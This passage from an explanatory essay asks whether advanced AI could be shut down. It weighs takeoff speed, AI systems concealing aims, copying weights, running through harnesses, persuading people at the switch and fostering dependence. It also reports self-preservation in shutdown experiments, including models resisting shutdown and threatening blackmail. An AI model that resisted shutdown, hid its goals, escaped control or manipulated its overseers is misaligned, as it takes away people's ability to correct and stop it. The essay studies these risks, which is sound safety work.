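Luuk's simulation, described earlier, illustrates both sides. If β is the probability that an agent deliberately picks the best hypothesis, and *r* is the fraction of hypotheses that are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is

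β + (1 − β)*r*

Luuk sets β at 0.9 for a superintelligent agent and 0.1 for an ordinary one. If half of all hypotheses are useful, their chances of finding a useful one are 95 and 55 percent, so the superintelligent agent is only about 1.7 times as fast. If hardly any are useful, its advantage approaches the limit of nine times.

| Setting | Time, ordinary agent | Time, superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
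|---|---|---|---|
| Most facts already known, no added useless hypotheses | 22 | 12 | 1.8 times |
| Most facts already known, three added useless hypotheses per real one | 98 | 13 | 7.5 times |
| Few facts known, nine added per real one, digital tests | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Few facts known, nine added per real one, physical tests | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |

A digital test takes one unit of time, and a physical test takes 100. The 1.8-fold speed-up comes only from the easiest setting, so it isn't a general estimate of how much faster a superintelligence would be. In the physical setting, the superintelligent agent was 82 times as fast as an agent that guesses almost entirely at random.

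For a shutdown, how long the agent's plan takes matters more than how much faster it is than a person. In the easiest setting, the superintelligent agent needs 12 tests. If each takes an hour, it finishes in half a day, well within a nine-day response time. A person would also finish within that time, in 22 hours. In the physical setting, the agent needs time for about ten tests one after another. If each takes a month, even a slow government would have time to act during those ten months. Luuk's argument is therefore reassuring about plans that need slow tests, but much less so about plans that need few tests or only quick ones.

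It also depends on how closely real research resembles the simulation. Luuk's agents learn only whether a single hypothesis is right or wrong, whereas a real scientist can design an experiment to answer several questions at once. Luuk replies that a new method also needs testing before anyone can rely on it, and that running many experiments in parallel doesn't shorten any of them. But he concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster, a possibility his simulation leaves out.

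In Luuk's own field, making a candidate drug takes days or weeks, testing it for toxicity takes weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. But some of the longest waits exist to protect patients, and a system that didn't care about harming people could skip them.

Calculation can also replace some tests. Luuk points out that physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. Engineers don't always need that kind of confirmation. The designers of the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima never fully tested it, because they trusted their calculations and many smaller experiments. A superintelligence might be able to rely on calculation more often than people can, but it would still need somebody to build its designs.

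### Harm without new science

The main reply to Luuk is that a system may not need new physical science to defeat a shutdown. It would be enough to have copies running where its developer can't reach them, control over the computers that carry out the shutdown, or people in authority who refuse to order it. The system could pursue all of these with existing knowledge, through a network connection and conversations with people.

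Luuk answers that people can make it harder to act on knowledge, even when the plan is purely digital. A bank can require two employees to approve a large transfer, and a power station can require a physical key. In the digital setting, ten slow approvals lengthened the superintelligent agent's work from about 11 units of time to 52. If a unit is an hour, the approvals add nearly two days. That is enough time for an automatic stop or an alert team to act, but not for a developer that needs nine days.

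Luuk argues that even if every complicated system has a flaw, finding it would not be enough for a superintelligence to get around the approvals. It would also need the access to exploit the flaw, and it would have to finish before the defenders reacted. This is a fair point about a particular bank or power station with good security. It is less reassuring about the world as a whole, because a superintelligence looking for somewhere to run its copies could choose the worst-defended machines.

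Persuasion raises a similar problem. Luuk argues that if several people must approve an action independently, a system can't succeed by fooling just one of them. That should work well against a quick deception, but less well against a trusted adviser like the one Good imagined, which had years to influence who held the approvers' jobs. People may also drop the approval requirement. Luuk acknowledges that companies are under commercial pressure to give AI systems wide permissions and to remove steps that slow them down.

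A system could also pay people to do its physical work, such as a laboratory to run an experiment or a building firm to put up a data centre, without either knowing who the customer was. The work wouldn't go any faster, but the system wouldn't need robots to begin.

Physical limits would probably delay when a system could do without people. Until it could run power stations, chip plants and repair crews by itself, it would depend on an economy run by people. Chip plants take so long to build that this dependence could last for years, even after a very fast takeoff in software. During those years, people could in principle stop the system at any time by shutting down the machines it used, provided they could manage without those machines.

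## Could the switch fail even if the takeoff is slow?

Even a takeoff that lasted decades could end with a system that people can't switch off, because speed is only one of six properties that make things hard to stop. The other five are familiar from things other than AI.

| Property | Why it makes stopping harder | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth in power | People can't react in time | A flash flood |
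| Hidden growth or hidden aims | Nobody sees a reason to act | Carbon monoxide in a house |
| Redundancy | Stopping one part leaves the others running | The internet |
| Dependence | Stopping it hurts the people who rely on it | A bank that is too big to fail |
| Defence | It can prevent or punish attempts to stop it | A state with nuclear weapons |
| Spread | It grows back as fast as people remove it | An invasive species |

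In a slow takeoff, a system could hide its aims, copy itself to other machines, talk people out of a shutdown, or become too useful to give up. One or two of these may be enough to make the switch fail.

### Concealment

A system whose aims conflict with people's does best to behave well while they can still stop it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a smarter-than-human AI to wait and hide its plans until it can get out of its developer's reach. If they are right, years of good behaviour are weak evidence of safety, because a friendly system and a patient hostile one would behave alike.

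Whether a system improves its chance of escape by waiting depends on how likely people are to retrain or replace it first. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success today and would have a 90 percent chance in a year. If the risk of retraining or replacement in the meantime is 20 percent, waiting raises the overall chance from 10 to 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9). But if the risk is 95 percent, waiting lowers it to 4.5 percent. Developers now release new leading models every few months, so a system that expected a successor with different aims might try to escape early, even though it would probably fail.

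That supports the usual objection to the argument, that weaker systems would try first and people would catch them. A system might also misjudge its chances and try too soon. The public would then see clumsy attempts long before a competent one and have time to respond.

The events of 2026 partly fit this picture. Egan (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed by early August that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. But there is no evidence that these agents were patiently hiding a plan. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel told Egan that they were "amoral" and just trying to complete their goals. Catching careless agents doesn't tell us whether people would catch a careful one, and OpenAI took about eight weeks to find even a careless agent's access to the Medicare portal.

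A warning also helps only if somebody acts on it. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that when companies saw models planning to steal their own weights, they explained each case away, for instance by saying the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test was contrived. This is too sweeping for 2026, since OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold in August. But a developer can also respond in a way that makes the next warning less likely. Training a model to stop showing signs of a hidden aim may remove the aim, or it may remove only the signs and leave the aim in place.

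Developers can't reliably distinguish these two outcomes by watching what a model does, so they would need to understand what happens inside it. Walid Saad, an engineer at Virginia Tech, says in USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that explaining how models work would help people predict their behaviour. Researchers can identify some of the internal patterns behind a model's answers, but nobody can inspect a leading model and certify that it has no hidden aims.

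### Copying

Once a copy is running on somebody else's machines, the developer's switch can't stop it. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models on the skills that such an escape would require, including obtaining computing power, copying weights, starting the copy on a new machine and keeping it running. In controlled settings, success rates rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years.

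The institute cautions that success in these settings doesn't mean a model could copy itself in real conditions. Real companies have stronger security, and their staff may notice and intervene. To escape, a model would also need all the skills in one attempt, so the success rates would multiply, as in the 32-step network test. With four equally hard stages, a 60 percent chance at each would mean about a 13 percent chance overall, and a 5 percent chance at each would mean about six in a million.

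The weights of a leading model are a very large file, so developers can make them slow to send out over a network. If a developer let no more than one megabyte a second leave the machines that hold the weights, a 1,000-gigabyte file would take more than 11 days to get out. Even a response that took nine days could interrupt the transfer, provided somebody noticed it. This limit is much cheaper than searching the world for copies afterwards. It doesn't help if the weights are already public, and it does little to stop an employee or a spy who walks out with a disk.

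People might also help the copy deliberately. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an escaped system could ask a rogue state for refuge in its data centre. That state would have the chips and the electricity, and might think a powerful AI was worth the risk. The obstacle to a shutdown would then be another government's refusal, which a faster switch would not remove.

An agent can also survive a shutdown without copying any weights if its harness (the software around the model) keeps running. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that the harness is like a stage and the model is like an actor who can be replaced by an understudy. If OpenAI cuts off the agent's access, the harness can send its requests to Anthropic, then to another American company or a Chinese one. Nguyen says a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can run anywhere on the internet.

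He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop, which overstates the difficulty for today's agents. The harness needs a working account with each company, and someone has to pay for it. If companies shared the details of a dangerous agent, they could refuse to serve it, and another company's model might refuse the task. A harness connected to a published model on its owner's computer would be harder to stop. But it would be limited to that model's abilities, so this route is most worrying if published models are nearly as capable as the best private ones.

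### Persuading the people at the switch

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks a superintelligence could talk people out of using a kill switch. *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* (Hogg, 2023) reported his prediction that AI would use manipulation to avoid being switched off. In September 2026, according to Business Today, he told CNN that kill switches won't work "in the long run" because a superintelligence will be much better than people at persuasion and will convince those in charge not to use them.

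Nobody can test a superintelligence, but researchers have compared current models with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

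The table gives the average change in opinion, in points, beyond the change after a chat about a non-political subject.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

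The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the subjects, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place. Even so, none of the human persuaders in these groups had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

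The AI's advantage came largely from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted well how much opinions changed. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which were false.

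AI's current advantage in persuasion seems to come more from making many plausible claims than from using insight into the listener to tailor them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting findings on tailoring: one study found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were much more persuasive, while another found only small effects.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence. But when the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

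These results support Hinton's premise better than his conclusion. The participants had no duty to resist and little to lose, whereas someone guarding a switch could have training, colleagues and a written rule. The experiments also involved strangers and text only. But an effect that fades after ten months would still last long enough if the system needed to delay a shutdown for an hour. A system that staff consult every day could renew its influence, and nobody has tested how the effects of repeated conversations add up.

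The obvious defence, keeping the system away from the people who decide, is difficult in practice because staff increasingly use AI to read logs and judge alerts. If the suspect model or a closely related one writes the summary a manager relies on, it can influence the decision without any direct contact with the manager. A developer could have an unrelated model or a person check the evidence, and could limit how much text reaches the decision-maker. The tie in the experiments suggests that such a limit might help, at least with present models.

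A system's chance of preventing a shutdown also depends on how many people must approve it. Suppose a system could talk each of three managers out of a shutdown half of the time, independently of the others. If all three had to agree, the system would block the shutdown 87.5 percent of the time. If any one of them could order it, the system would have to persuade all three, and would succeed only 12.5 percent of the time. Requiring several approvals makes a dangerous action harder, as Luuk argues, but it also makes a shutdown easier to prevent. Letting any one manager stop the system, however, leads to more mistaken shutdowns.

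### Dependence

A system wouldn't need to persuade anybody if people already had good reasons to keep it running. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, makes this argument in *Takeover Not Required*. The most capable system will usually be the most useful one, so companies and governments will connect it to whatever it can improve. A dangerous system wouldn't have to seize the power grid or the banks, because people would already have given it control of them.

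Competition pushes in the same direction. The essay describes two hypothetical investment firms with equally good AI traders. One employs people to check and understand every recommendation, while the other follows them blindly and makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day. If the AI trades better than people, the careless firm makes much more money, and its rivals have to copy it or lose their customers.

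Each improvement also changes what people consider normal. Suppose AI raises the number of lives a hospital saves each week from 100 to 200. A year later, a proposal to remove the AI looks like a decision to let 100 patients die every week, even though the hospital would only return to its earlier standard. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, told AFP that growing dependence is a more concrete risk than AI developing a will of its own, according to NDTV.

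Officials might hesitate to order a shutdown even when it was the right choice. Suppose, in another invented example, that switching off all advanced models for a month would cause 4,000 deaths. Officials think there is a 1 percent chance that the models are about to cause a disaster that would kill a million people. If a shutdown would prevent that disaster, it would save 10,000 lives on average, more than the 4,000 it would take. But in 99 cases out of 100, the officials would have caused 4,000 deaths to prevent something that was never going to happen, and they could seldom prove afterwards that they had been right to act.

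In MIRI's historical example, the American government considered cutting the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute to Thomas Edison after his death in 1931. Critics objected that this would endanger lives and cost tens of millions of dollars, and President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. A tribute is a poor comparison for an emergency, as MIRI partly concedes, but it argues that people would have to agree there was an emergency before acting, and that a costly shutdown would attract organised opposition.

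People's dependence on a technology doesn't make shutting it down politically impossible when officials believe in the danger. On the morning of 11 September 2001, American aviation officials ordered about 4,500 aircraft to land, and the sky was almost clear within about two and a half hours. Nobody had rehearsed a shutdown on that scale, airlines lost a great deal of money, and millions of people depended on air travel. But the officials acted after the country had watched aircraft hit buildings. In an AI emergency, it might be too late for a shutdown by the time the evidence was that clear.

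The hospital example also leaves out the option of going back to last year's model, which might save, say, 190 lives a week instead of 200. Many Fable 5 customers could similarly use an older model in June 2026. This option makes a shutdown far easier to accept, but the hospital has to keep the older model working and practise changing over to it, and the option fails if people distrust the older model too. If the hospital has to stop using all AI, it needs staff who still remember how to work without it.

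Dependence can be emotional as well as economic. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested, some because they thought of it as a friend. The company restored it for paying customers within days. The users' wishes were reasonable and nothing dangerous followed, but a government trying to withdraw a widely loved model during an ambiguous emergency would face the same protests. Developers also earn their income from the systems they would have to stop.

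### Would a system resist being switched off?

Concealment and persuasion require a system that acts to keep itself running, which it can do without fearing death. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," and almost any other task also gives a machine a reason to avoid being stopped before it has finished.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts that staying switched on helps with many goals but points out that a system can have several. If one of them is to respect what people want, it may outweigh the advantage of staying switched on. A catastrophe that destroyed humanity would also set back many goals, so a system that pursued them would have reason to avoid causing one. The conclusion that a dangerous system would probably resist shutdown depends on assumptions about which goals it has and how it weighs them.

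In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied which goals would make a machine leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. The robot can carry out its plan immediately, which bypasses the switch, or it can switch itself off. It can also show the human the plan and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

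Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the plan is worth +10 to the human and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human always judges correctly, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot does best to leave the switch working, because the human knows something that it doesn't.

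Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice a fraction *e* of the time. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting immediately only if *e* is below 40 percent. The table gives the same calculation for more confident robots.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting immediately | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
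|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In this example, the robot leaves the switch alone as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is completely certain will defer only to a human who never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to let the toddler switch it off, because the car has better information than the toddler about what it should do. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result when the human first communicates a preference. If the human's judgement is imperfect, a robot with no uncertainty will disable the switch.

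This could make a superintelligence hard to control, since it might reasonably see every human as the toddler. But the uncertainty in the game is about what people want, and people may remain better judges of that than a machine that knows far more about everything else. The designer also can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with little idea of what people want will be less useful: it will keep asking about good plans or abandon them.

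The proof also assumes that the robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human. A robot with some other aim has no such reason to wait. In the game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's choice. If it could learn about people's wishes another way, it might disable the switch first, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. Today's language models learn from text and from rewards for their answers, and nobody has shown that this makes them aim to do what is best for people while staying uncertain about what that is, as the game requires.

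### Palisade's shutdown experiments

Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how 13 leading models respond to a shutdown. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, it received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it prevented the shutdown and went on to answer later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of trials.

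The researchers then told the models in advance to allow a shutdown. Resistance fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When they added that this instruction overrode all others, Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent. The result depends heavily on the exact instructions. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that across more than 100,000 trials, the highest resistance rate under an explicit instruction not to interfere was 97 percent.

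Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind think unclear instructions explain these results better than a drive to survive does. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, they describe a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their stricter measure counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even an attempt to save the work first.

| What they told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
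|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it should comply | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown matters more than the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |

The last result matters most for their argument, since a wish to survive should be strongest when the alternative is permanent replacement. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied fully under either of the two clearest instructions. All three models complied every time if the shutdown came after they had finished the task. Gemini's written reasoning often seemed to treat the situation as a possible puzzle. In 89 percent of the cases where it had received advance notice and still failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge.

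Palisade's researchers also attribute much of the resistance to a drive to finish the task. The remaining disagreement is about how worrying this drive is. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that people had predicted exactly this danger, that a system with a goal would work out that staying on helps it reach that goal. A developer can forbid one form of resistance in the instructions, but can't list every form in advance. Nanda replied that if a clear instruction reliably takes priority, people can control the system's goals, and that he would worry much more about a model with lasting goals of its own.

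Another commenter raised evidence that fits the DeepMind explanation less well. In tests Anthropic published in 2025, models read fictional company emails and learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Many threatened to reveal the affair. Most models still did this when the researchers gave them no particular goal and told them their replacement had the same aims. Anthropic couldn't say how much of this behavior came from a desire to survive, how much from bad reasoning, and how much from suspicion of the set-up.

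Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer too much from Palisade's results. Resistance in the test could do no serious harm, it was one study of one task, persistent resistance came mainly from Grok 4, and clearer instructions reduced or removed the problem. The first reason is the strongest, because a model that ignores a shutdown to finish some arithmetic might still allow one that would prevent a disaster. The third understates the problem a little, since all three of the most capable models usually resisted unless told not to.

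Full compliance in a test doesn't guarantee full compliance in use. After 1,000 trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3 percent. Based on Chan and colleagues' figures, OpenAI might run 1.2 million copies, and at that rate about 3,600 of them wouldn't comply. For now this is mostly a nuisance, because an operator can end a program without its cooperation. The model in the Palisade test could reach the shutdown mechanism, but a careful developer would put it out of reach.

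### Tests from 2026

More recent tests are designed to distinguish self-preservation from the pursuit of a task. In one, called TBSP, a model decides whether a company should replace an existing AI system with a new one. The model is the existing system in one version and the replacement in the other. *Existential Indifference* explains that the test looks for inconsistency, since a biased model invents switching costs when it would be replaced and dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement. This is a good design because it doesn't require judging whether replacement is the right decision. However, it measures biased advice rather than sabotage.

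*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) notes that other researchers have examined whether a model will act to preserve a different model. That could matter where one AI supervises another, since the supervisor might fail to report a problem that would lead to a shutdown. The paper itself tests whether adjusting a very small model's internal activity makes it more likely to choose stopping over continuing in invented situations. It cautions that a preference for continuing in such a test doesn't show that the model has a motive to preserve itself.

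Researchers can also produce the behaviour deliberately through training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on examples that treat their continued operation as valuable, because a shutdown would lose unfinished work and working relationships. The researchers then tested the models in 36 new situations involving shutdown, replacement and similar threats, in conversations of up to eight turns, and the models argued for their own survival in these as well. One conversation that scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation contained open argument but no refusal or deception.

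The researchers in that experiment chose the examples and knew what they were teaching. A developer that rewards a model for finishing long tasks despite every obstacle could unintentionally teach something similar, and would find out only by testing for it.
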